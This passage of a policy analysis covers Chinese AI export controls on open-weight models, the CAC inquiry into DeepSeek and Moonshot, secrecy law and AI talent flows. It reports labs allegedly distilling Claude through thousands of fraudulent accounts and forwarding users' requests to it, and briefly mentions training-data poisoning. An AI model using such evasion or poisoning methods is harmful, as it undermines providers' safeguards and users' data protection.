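Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Chinese officials usually direct this criticism at Washington. Foreign governments can now make the same criticism of China's list, although Chinese diplomats can cite the concessions for open source in response.

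### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke. According to Cheung and Wang, it beat every rival on a leaderboard for frontend coding (writing the parts of a website or app that users see). Developers compared the models' work without knowing which model produced it. The test was narrow and did not show that K3 was the best model overall. Still, a Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download had beaten the leading closed models at a commercially valuable task.

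Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded the model's full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

Webster argues that the Chinese government could have stopped the release, by legal or other means, and that officials therefore did not consider it an unacceptable risk. He draws the same conclusion about DeepSeek V4 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2. The inference is stronger for K3 because officials almost certainly knew the release was coming. They had eleven days between the announcement and the upload, during a conference where K3 was one of the main attractions, and they had reportedly been discussing limits on advanced models with other companies that month.

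But their inaction does not amount to formal approval. Officials may have disagreed, or been unwilling to block a celebrated model days after Xi had praised open source. K3 also seems to have been less dangerous than its coding results might suggest. Webster cites an American and British government assessment that found recent top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber capability. Officials have accepted the release of a very good coding model, but they have not yet had to decide whether to accept the release of one that leads the world in hacking.

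### The first release of a model

MOFCOM's announcement excludes technology that is already public, so K3's weights should fall outside the proposed controls despite the model's size. The exclusion does not cover models that have not yet been released.

The automatic licence is meant to fill this gap. Under it, the first open release of a restricted model counts as an export, so the developer must apply for the licence. After the upload, the weights are public and the exclusion applies. Officials therefore have to use the catalogue just before the release if they want to stop the weights from spreading.

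It is less clear how automatic the licence would be. The spokesperson said the process would "largely" (基本) allow export as soon as a company reports it, but did not say when officials could refuse or delay it. A published deadline, after which the licence took effect unless officials objected, would address most of the concerns of companies with a fixed launch date.

The treatment of prohibited technology is also uncertain. The spokesperson offered the automatic licence for open-sourcing "AI technologies" in general. But Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export prohibited technology at all. A developer probably could not publish a model trained on core data, whatever the general policy on open source.

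The concession raises the opposite problem for restricted tools that find software vulnerabilities. Read literally, it would let a developer publish such a tool under an automatic licence, while selling it to one trusted foreign security company would need a full review. Officials may not intend this, and the final catalogue could exclude dangerous tools from the concession.

The controls would also be hard to apply to an unreleased update to a public model. The old weights are outside the controls, and the developer could argue that most of the technology has already been released. But the improvement may be what a competitor wants. Unpublished training methods are a simpler case because they stay on the restricted list after the weights are released.

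Suppose a company uploads a restricted model without applying. The weights are then public, and stopping other people from passing them on would be pointless. The exclusion makes sense only if it protects those later users but leaves the company liable for the first release. That is the natural reading, though the announcement does not state it.

### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration. English-language reports made this sound like a larger decision. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes it as an approval in the headline, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights".

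The Chinese post makes a weaker claim, saying only that they carried out the registration formalities (履行登记手续) and completed open-sourcing and licensing for use abroad. The catalogue was still a draft, so there was no new licence for them to obtain. Officials could have objected privately and apparently did not, but registration alone does not prove that officials examined and approved the models.

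MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-sourcing and overseas licensing of several recently released and forthcoming models, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker because it comes from Yuyuan Tantian, and Stan says DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

MiniMax's filing indicates that a company can register a model before its first release, and can do so within a week, which leaves little time for a detailed technical review. The filing also shows that MiniMax treated an open release as requiring registration. The announcement's list of situations that require registration does not mention open source, but an open-source licence permits use abroad.

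MiniMax's reason for registering models it had already released is less clear. Perhaps it had offered some of them only through an API, or planned to license unpublished technology along with the public weights. It may also have been cautious, because registering takes little effort and a listed company has investors to reassure.

Chinese business media presented the registrations as good news for the industry. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), an unnamed brokerage analyst says many foreign customers had been waiting to see whether Chinese models posed a compliance risk. An unnamed start-up founder says smaller companies had held back abroad because they had to judge the limits for themselves. Both expect the registrations to help, but neither could yet point to a customer who had signed up as a result.

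### Releases since the draft

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro the same week. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a "3T-class" open-weight model, meaning it has around three trillion parameters. At that size it would be on the restricted list if the draft were final. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. The draft therefore did not stop a leading company from publishing its flagship model, even though the registration duty was in force.

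Moonshot made one concession to security by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) also highlighted the deliberate limit on cyberattacks. It is not known whether officials asked for the change. The protection is partial, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further, including on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

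A refusal would be much harder to observe than a release. If officials told a company to keep a model closed, the company could offer it through an API and say it needed the revenue. Alibaba and ByteDance already had closed models before the draft, so another one would not be good evidence of official pressure. A better sign would be a company missing an announced date for releasing weights without giving a technical explanation, or several companies closing their best models at about the same time.

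### What could change Beijing's judgement

Cyber capability is the most likely reason for a change. Webster considers it entirely possible that the risk of attacks on Chinese interests will lead China to favour control. Mark Witzke, a technology policy scholar quoted by Shen (2026), expects that China may follow the United States in judging some models too dangerous to release, especially in open form, as their cyber and biological risks approach those of Anthropic's Mythos. Criminals in China and abroad could use an open Chinese model with such abilities.

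Political dissent is a less likely trigger. Webster notes that people in China go online under several layers of identity checks and surveillance, and that running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. A dissident with a downloaded model would still have to reach the public through state-monitored platforms.

If Chinese laboratories overtook American ones, the argument that releasing open weights leaks technology would be stronger. The Zhipu engineer's reassurance would no longer hold, because publishing the best model in the world would give American companies something they did not have. Officials might then let companies release the weights of older models but ask them to keep the newest ones closed for some months. The October draft already includes a point at which officials could impose such a delay.

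The benefits of openness could also shrink. If Chinese companies had enough chips to serve the world from their own data centres, they would have less need for users to run the models on their own hardware. Schaefer points out that rising training costs make closed models more attractive as a source of revenue, so companies might stop releasing weights before officials asked them to. Cheung and Wang note that by July, the discussion in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin. Chinese developers would lose some of their American users under a ban, but open release could become more valuable to Beijing as a way of winning users everywhere else.

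## Secrets sent to foreign models and the inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

Chinese information can also reach foreign companies through what people type into a chatbot. In September 2026, the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Anthropic's model, Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources. If so, most users could not have noticed and would have believed that a Chinese model was answering them.

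### Anthropic's allegations

The inquiry followed Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 154-page report published on 10 September that accused seven Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling Claude on a large scale. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Only some of the campaigns allegedly involved the laboratories' own customers.

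| Laboratory | Exchanges counted in 2026 | Alleged use of people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | No forwarding of customers' requests described |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | Forwarded some Kimi users' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Did the same for selected users of outside coding tools |
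| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | No forwarding of customers' requests described |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Saved users' sessions and replayed them to Claude afterwards |
| SenseTime | No figure | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | No figure | Ran a service reselling American models through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges |

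Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some customers' questions to Claude and kept part of the exchanges as training material. In *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, the Taiwanese journalist Lin (林, 2026) points out that a distilled model can answer questions on its own, while forwarding depends on the foreign model for each answer. Forwarding also carries a greater risk of leaks, because real requests can contain anything users have uploaded.

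Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period, spread over 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, few enough for each account to resemble an ordinary customer. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of the total traffic, so it is unclear how much came from real users. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that most of it was for training, whereas WDEZ, an American radio station, says the two laboratories routed live conversations instead of sending bulk queries.

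Some requests were very sensitive. A Kimi user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese firms. Through DeepSeek, an employee of a Chinese technology company revealed the specifications and strategic objectives of a flagship AI programme, and engineers revealed their work on a case management system for a city's police.

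Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and outsiders cannot check its claims because it has not released the logs behind them. Still, its examples are specific enough for the CAC to compare with the companies' own records. Anthropic says in its overview that laboratories rerouted requests without users' knowledge or permission, but in the Moonshot case study it says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. Whether users knew and agreed matters legally because Chinese privacy law depends heavily on notice and consent.

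### What is known about the inquiry

The CAC summoned all seven companies and soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples Anthropic had given, according to one of The Information's reporters, quoted by Stan. CAC staff visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to judge how serious the leak was. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, relaying the report, says the government feared that sensitive military, police and corporate data had been exposed to the United States.

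Neither company has commented publicly on the inquiry. When Bloomberg asked about Anthropic's original allegation, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside office hours.

On 22 September the inquiry was still open and officials had not decided on a penalty. No outcome appears to have become public by early December. The inquiry evidently did not stop either company from doing business, since a month later DeepSeek had reportedly registered technology exports with MOFCOM and Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Rahmoune (2026) reports in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other Chinese AI firms began their own audits. All these accounts of the inquiry originate with The Information, so the evidence is limited.

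The CAC's choice of targets suggests that it was more concerned about Chinese data leaving the country than about Chinese companies copying Claude. DeepSeek and Moonshot were the two companies accused of sending Chinese military, police or corporate information to an American company. Alibaba allegedly ran by far the largest distillation campaign, but it was not the focus. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations, but many of them had come through services popular in Europe and the United States.

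None of the accounts identifies the law the CAC was applying. The closest fit is Article 11 of the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which forbids providers to "illegally provide users' input information and usage records to others" (非法向他人提供使用者的输入信息和使用记录). The ban covers recipients in China as well as abroad.

Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company that sends personal data abroad must generally tell the people concerned who will receive it and obtain their separate consent. Fines for serious breaches can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A general line in Moonshot's privacy policy would probably not satisfy the law, and the person in the Chengdu footage was not a Kimi user.

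Some of the material could also be "important data", which companies may not send abroad without a CAC security assessment. In its 2021 rules for the car industry, the CAC classified data on the movement of people and vehicles around military zones as important data. Those rules do not cover chatbots, but they suggest how officials might view the cameras in Chengdu.

### A researcher who pastes code into a foreign chatbot

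A researcher in Shanghai who wanted to paste unpublished training code into Claude to find a bug would probably go through a reseller, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Anthropic says that such resellers often save exchanges without telling their users, and that laboratories buy the transcripts. The code could therefore reach a Chinese competitor as well as an American company.

Whether he has broken secrecy law depends on whether the code is classified. Under the State Secrets Law, information, including scientific and technological information, becomes a state secret when an authorised body classifies it through a legal procedure. A private laboratory normally cannot make its code a state secret just because the code is valuable. Nobody may send classified material over the public internet without approved protection, so pasting it into a Chinese chatbot would also be a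 breach.

The 2024 revision of the secrecy law, in force since 1 May of that year, added a provision on "work secrets" (工作秘密). These are matters that state bodies and other organisations covered by the law produce or obtain in their work, and that are not state secrets but would cause "certain adverse effects" (一定不利影响) if leaked. Unpublished code at a state research institute could qualify. The organisation must protect its work secrets under detailed rules, which the law leaves to a separate document. Civil servants already had a duty to keep work secrets before the revision.

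Criminal law can cover more. Anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or "intelligence" (情报) to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison. In a 2001 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters that bear on national security and interests and are not public, or should not be. Sending such material abroad over the internet counts as supplying it. A missing secrecy mark is no defence if the sender knew, or should have known, that the material bore on national security.

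The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, extended protection beyond state secrets and intelligence to "other documents, data, materials and articles" related to national security and interests (其他关系国家安全和利益的文件、数据、资料、物品). But this kind of espionage requires a foreign party to carry out, direct or fund the act, or someone in China to collude with a foreign party. An ordinary request for help with a bug does not meet this test, because Anthropic did not ask for the code. That would change if a foreign company had paid the researcher to upload it.

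| The researcher's code | Main legal risk | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a classified project | State Secrets Law and Criminal Law | Discipline, and possibly prosecution for supplying a secret abroad |
| Internal to a state institute but unclassified | Work secrets provision | Discipline; prosecution if officials treat the code as intelligence |
| Owned by a private company | Trade secret law and the employment contract | Dismissal or a lawsuit; export rules if the technology is restricted |
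| Mixed with user records or important data | Privacy and data security laws | Penalties mainly for the organisation responsible for the data |

The export rules may not cover the third case, because pasting code into a chatbot is hard to call trade, investment or cooperation. They would be more likely to apply if the researcher uploaded the code as part of a joint project with a foreign laboratory.

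A Kimi or DeepSeek user, by contrast, chose a Chinese service and had no obvious reason to expect a foreign recipient. If Anthropic is right, the company knew where the requests were going, but it may not have known which ones contained secrets. The user with the surveillance footage might still be in trouble, because if the footage was classified, uploading it to a commercial chatbot was a breach whether or not Moonshot forwarded it.

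Chinese secrecy officials have publicised a case much like the one in the table's first row. A researcher at an institute that did classified work was short of time and uploaded core data and experimental results to an AI writing app to produce a report. Classified information leaked, and the institute disciplined him.

### Warnings from the Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security used to say little in public. It opened an account on the messaging app WeChat in summer 2023, and in its first article, on 1 August, it said that counter-espionage "requires the mobilisation of the whole of society" (需要全社会动员). It has since published regular warnings, often illustrated by cases in which it gives only the person's surname.

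In late December 2025, the ministry described an employee who broke the rules by using an open-source AI tool on internal documents. The computer was open to the internet and had no password, which let someone abroad download sensitive files. Running open-weight models in-house therefore protects secrets only if the organisation also secures its machines.

Other AI warnings from the ministry have little to do with leakage. On 5 August 2025 it warned about "data poisoning" (数据投毒), the contamination of training data with false or harmful material. It said a dataset with 0.01% false text could increase a model's harmful output by 11.2%.

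The ministry's warnings about recruitment concern people with access to secrets in many fields. On 11 August 2023 it announced the case of Zeng, an employee of a military industrial group who had gone to Italy to study. The ministry said an American intelligence officer at the US embassy in Rome had befriended Zeng and offered money and help with emigration in return for military information. On 4 September 2024 it warned students with access to sensitive research that foreign spies might pose as scholars or consultants, or as "handsome men" and "beautiful women" looking for romance. On 19 March 2025 it publicised the death sentence of Liu, a former assistant engineer at a research institute who had copied secret files before resigning and sold them to a foreign spy agency.

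The ministry chooses which cases to publish and omits most of the details needed to check them. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often foreign agencies target Chinese researchers, though better evidence of what the ministry wants people to be suspicious of. None of the three recruitment warnings concerned the developer of a leading AI model. One described a false professor offering a student a research post, and a real offer may look much the same.

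### Distillation as an accusation

Anthropic made its first public accusation on 23 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that the company blamed DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for more than 16 million exchanges through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusation as part of a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate training method. According to 林, an Anthropic researcher told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models but objects to rivals doing so without permission.

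On 22 July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model. On 8 September, US law enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting information from American models on a large scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Chinese officials mostly rejected these charges. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance and a commitment to sharing, and said that politicising technology and trade served nobody's interests (北京青年报's *白宫官员指责月之暗面复制Anthropic模型 外交部回应* (2026)). His colleague Mao Ning gave a similar answer in September. According to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), MOFCOM said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law (于事无凭，于法无据). It also accused Washington of trying to monopolise the AI industry.

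These statements were responses to American officials, and Mao and MOFCOM spoke before Anthropic published its allegations about user data. The CAC could therefore investigate the data without directly contradicting them. A public penalty would be more awkward, because it would confirm that a celebrated Chinese company had relied on an American model to answer its customers. This may partly explain the official silence. The inquiry also suggests that the government may not have known everything the laboratories were doing, though another agency could have known what the CAC did not.

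Accusations in the other direction mostly concern American hypocrisy. TMTPost's *Anthropic之恶* ("The Evil of Anthropic"), a Chinese commentary, says that Anthropic's idea of AI safety looks more and more like a business. Critics can also cite the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This criticism is fair, but it does not answer the claim that Moonshot sent its customers' files to Claude.

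Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly accused a named foreign company of distilling a Chinese model. MOFCOM's phrase "improper diffusion" could cover distillation, but the October draft leaves the problem to developers. Developers have had limited grounds for complaint so far, since many of the best Chinese models are public and DeepSeek's terms for its R1 model explicitly allow others to distill it. A Chinese accusation would become more likely if a closed model such as ByteDance's Doubao had abilities that American laboratories lacked.

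### Secrecy and ordinary science

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the DeepSeek and Moonshot affair is the strongest argument for leakage controls in recent Chinese AI policy. Information about police systems, a company's AI strategy and cameras near military sites reached a foreign company, whose staff read enough of it to describe it in public. In the Manus case, by comparison, officials never said publicly what had leaked. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate, but does not say whether it did so with these requests.

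The objection is that China's secrecy categories are too vague for researchers to follow. A scientist cannot easily tell whether code without a classification mark would have "certain adverse effects" or bears on "national security and interests". Officials can answer these questions after something has gone wrong, so the safest response for researchers is to withhold even material that nobody would have objected to.

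In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended foreign universities' access to several collections, including dissertations and conference papers, though readers in China could still consult them. It cited the rules on sending data abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) seems to have recognised part of this problem, because in March 2024 it exempted data from academic cooperation from its export procedures if they contain no personal information or important data.

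Defenders of the secrecy law can also point to its safeguards for state secrets, though these do little for someone worried about work secrets or intelligence. The 2024 revision requires regular review of what is classified and encourages organisations to mark which passages in a document are secret, so a researcher could discuss the rest.

The affair is a stronger argument for narrow rules than for broad ones. Article 11 already forbids chatbot companies from illegally passing on users' requests, and the CAC can enforce it without deciding whether each request affects national security. A clear list of what staff may not upload, with approved tools for everything else, would deal with most careless uploads. The wider espionage categories would add little in either case, yet a researcher has to consider them when a foreign colleague asks to see unpublished code.

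## Effects on research exchange, founders and talent

Most of the figures quoted about Chinese AI talent describe 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show the effects of the new controls. The travel restrictions on private AI specialists reportedly began at the start of 2026, and the Manus order and the exit-ban order came later that year. The milder travel controls reported in 2025 probably affected too few people to change national statistics. The older studies are still useful as a baseline because they record what Chinese researchers were doing before most of the controls existed.

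### Where researchers trained in China work

The longest series of figures, started by the think tank MacroPolo, covers people whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* sets out the main questions: where top researchers come from, where they work now, and what career path they took. It uses the country of a person's undergraduate degree as a proxy for origin, so someone who grew up in Shanghai but went to college in Boston counts as American.

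MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, with 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of them, a much larger sample than in earlier editions. The table puts their results beside the 2019 figures, which come from 675 authors and appear in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

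| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a Chinese undergraduate degree, as a share of all authors | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those Chinese-trained authors who were in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Authors in China, as a share of all authors | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors in the United States, as a share of all authors | 59% | 46% | 34% |

Small differences between the editions mean little. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang give 28% for China and 42% for the United States, which differ slightly from the figures in the table. The trend is too large to be an accident of sampling, and The Economist found a similar one in a separate analysis. It put the share of NeurIPS authors who started out in China at 29% in 2019 and 51% in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

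China's share of the world's top researchers grew because its universities produced more of them and more of those researchers stayed in China. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed.

- 2022: 46% × 57% = 26% of all authors
- 2025: 57% × 69% = 39% of all authors
- 2025, if the share staying had not changed since 2022: 57% × 57% = 32% of all authors

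About six of the 13 points of growth would therefore have happened without any improvement in retention. Retention also rose faster before 2022 than after, by 20 points compared with 12. The pandemic probably explains part of the earlier rise, since both countries restricted travel. The share of researchers staying in China had almost doubled before officials reportedly began requiring private AI specialists to get approval for trips.

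The same figures suggest that China employs very few top researchers from elsewhere. Chinese-trained people who stayed make up 39% of all authors, and everyone working in China makes up 41%, so foreign-trained researchers are only a few percent of China's total. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative grants over the past two years. These seem to have had little effect on AI recruitment so far, as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) also reports.

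Ma and Yang say that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. About 34% of the sample worked in the United States and 13% had studied there as undergraduates. The difference, 21% of some 10,300 people, is about 2,160, which is close to the reported US gain. The net figures thus count everyone who has moved at any time since college, not just in 2025, so China's loss includes people who left 20 years ago.

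### Researchers who had already moved to the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese undergraduate degree and a post at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. Of those 87 researchers, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

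Sheehan called it "honestly quite surprising" how well the United States had retained Chinese AI researchers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. They had faced visa delays, the pandemic and a series of indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they had felt racially profiled by the US government.

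The ten who went back were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot. The number of people who move can therefore understate what a country gains or loses, including when people leave China.

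### The people behind DeepSeek

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people named on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a successful Chinese laboratory. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published the study, says they could establish the background of 201. Of these, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones.

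Only 49 of the 201 researchers (24%) had ever held an American research post. Johnston and Zegart found that 63% of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States, and that nearly 70% now worked in China.

In an update for the Hoover Institution (2026), the same researchers added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026). The pool grew to 356 authors, 271 of them with known affiliations. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down slightly from 55.2% a year earlier. Among authors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China.

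This result seems to clash with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 of 100 stayed in the United States. The difference comes from how the researchers chose their samples. Anyone who writes papers for DeepSeek is likely to live in China, so a list of DeepSeek authors contains many returnees and few of the people who stayed at Google. The 70.3% describes DeepSeek's staff, not the chance that a Chinese researcher in California will go home.

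The update is one of the few studies with any data from after the controls began, and the controls reportedly cover DeepSeek. It counts 31 people who appear on all seven papers. The core team was the same size a year earlier, which suggests that few central figures had left. The number of people with American experience rose from 49 to 80. If all 80 are among the 271 with known affiliations, their share rose from 24% to about 30%. One would expect that share to have fallen if returnees were already avoiding DeepSeek.

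Neither comparison is strong evidence. Johnston and Zegart used different rules for including authors in the two studies, a paper can list people who have since resigned, and most people who worked on V4 probably joined before 2026. Only a paper from 2027 or 2028 could show whether DeepSeek is still hiring people from abroad.

### Signs since early 2026

Most of the evidence about the months since the controls began consists of individual cases. Chinese companies still attend conferences abroad. 雷峰网's *ICML 2026现场直击* (2026) describes large Chinese technology firms competing for recruits at a leading machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. A team from Tsinghua University won a best paper award there, according to 雷峰网's *ICML 2026 开幕，清华团队获最佳论文奖，DeepMind 经典巨作拿下时间检验奖* (2026). But the approval system reportedly concerns a company's most important researchers, who could stay at home while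 recruiters and junior authors attend.

This year's NeurIPS could provide a better test because it will be held at three sites, in Sydney from 6 December and in Atlanta and Paris a few days later (NeurIPS, 2026). If Chinese attendance fell only in Atlanta, the cause could be American visas or the Chinese advice to avoid the United States. If senior people from Alibaba and DeepSeek were also missing from Sydney and Paris while their junior colleagues attended, travel approval would be a much more likely explanation.

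People have continued to move to China. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) names ten who did so in the first half of 2026, from a Nobel Prize winner to the creator of the first plant identification app. Not all of them work on AI. Senior scientists usually negotiate such moves long in advance, so several may have decided before the travel rules became known in May. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) also reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back. These accounts show that the controls have not stopped returns, but not how many more people might have returned without the controls.

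At least one AI company has left China. MiroMind, founded by the entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, moved its remaining staff to Singapore and Redwood City, California, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Aesop Academy (2026). The report appeared on 22 April, five days before the Manus order, so the order cannot have caused the move, though Manus's founders had reportedly been unable to leave China since March. MiroMind's reasons are not clear from the report.

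The best-known start-up affected, Manus, however, had no trouble raising money from Chinese investors after its sale to Meta was undone. A founder could conclude that it is better to stay in China, or that a company which has tried to leave will have to rely on Chinese money. Manus was famous and its revenue was growing fast, so its experience is weak evidence of the terms an unknown start-up would get.

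DeepSeek's publishing habits do not seem to have changed much by the spring. Its V4 paper still named its authors, which allowed Johnston and Zegart to count them. A laboratory worried about rivals recruiting its staff could easily publish under its company name alone, so dropping individual names would be an early sign of greater caution.

Joint papers with foreign researchers and the number of start-ups incorporated abroad would also be useful measures, but both respond slowly to policy. A paper published in late 2026 may come from a project that began in 2024. Founders who avoid China from the start may never appear in Chinese records, so researchers would have to find them through their education and earlier jobs.

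### Whether the controls keep talent in China

Supporters of the controls argue that top AI specialists are scarce and that foreign companies are trying to hire them. Foreign demand is strong. A leaked list suggested that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, the Chinese-trained share of top researchers working in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, despite the political tension.

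Many Chinese researchers in America went there as graduate students, like those in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who came for doctorates and stayed, so these numbers do not show that American companies are hiring away much of the staff of Chinese laboratories. Making an established DeepSeek engineer ask permission to travel does not stop a 22-year-old from leaving Peking University for a doctorate at Stanford. If the aim is to have more AI researchers in China, the controls come too late in a career. They make more sense as a way to protect what particular people know about training particular models.

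China has plenty of AI researchers. The research data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active ones there and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* says that China has more than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The shortage is of people who can lead work on a frontier model, who number a few hundred or a few thousand. Supporters can fairly reply that statistics on 10,000 conference authors are a poor way to judge a policy aimed at so small a group.

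A made-up example shows that the policy could succeed and still barely change China's retention rate. Suppose that officials put 500 people on the approval list, that 50 of them would otherwise have taken jobs abroad within a year, and that the controls stopped all 50. About 5,900 people in the Carnegie sample have Chinese undergraduate degrees. Even if all 50 were among them, the retention rate would rise by less than one percentage point, compared with the 12 points it gained in three years without the policy.

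The claim that the controls protect a scarce asset is hard to refute but has little direct support. If the claim is true, important people at the affected companies should leave less often than similar people elsewhere. The stable core team at DeepSeek is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that the company was famous, well funded and an interesting place to work.

Some people who worry about losing talent recommend alternatives to coercive controls. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* advises Australia and its partners not to copy China's controls, and recommends better funding, a sense of civic purpose and carefully designed research-security safeguards. China's State Council had itself suggested shares and stock options in its 2025 opinions.

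### Whether they drive talent away

Critics expect the controls to backfire. A Chinese researcher in California who might have gone home for a few years could decide not to if they would need official permission to leave again. Bloomberg's September report, as summarised by InternetUA, predicted that people with global ambitions might have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Some students would presumably leave before their work was important enough to put them on a list.

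The reasoning is plausible, because the option to leave again is part of what makes returning attractive. Those who might stay away also tend to be valuable. The 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience average 4,108 citations each, more than any other group in the Hoover Institution update. A few very famous papers can inflate that average, and citations do not measure how much someone contributes to making a model work. Still, a policy that discouraged even a handful of people like Yang Zhilin from returning could harm China more than keeping ordinary engineers would help it.

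More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers have never worked outside China, so the company could probably survive a fall in the number of researchers returning from abroad. It would find it harder to replace what returnees bring from foreign laboratories, such as research habits and contacts. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS in Singapore, expects well-connected founders and elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile, and warns that "what stops moving is the tacit layer".

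Li was describing American visa rules and export controls as well as Chinese restrictions. The Chinese travel rules alone would have almost the opposite effect, since they reportedly restrict the elite and leave most students free to travel. If exchange between ordinary researchers shrinks in the next few years, the Chinese controls will be only one possible cause, and probably not the main one.

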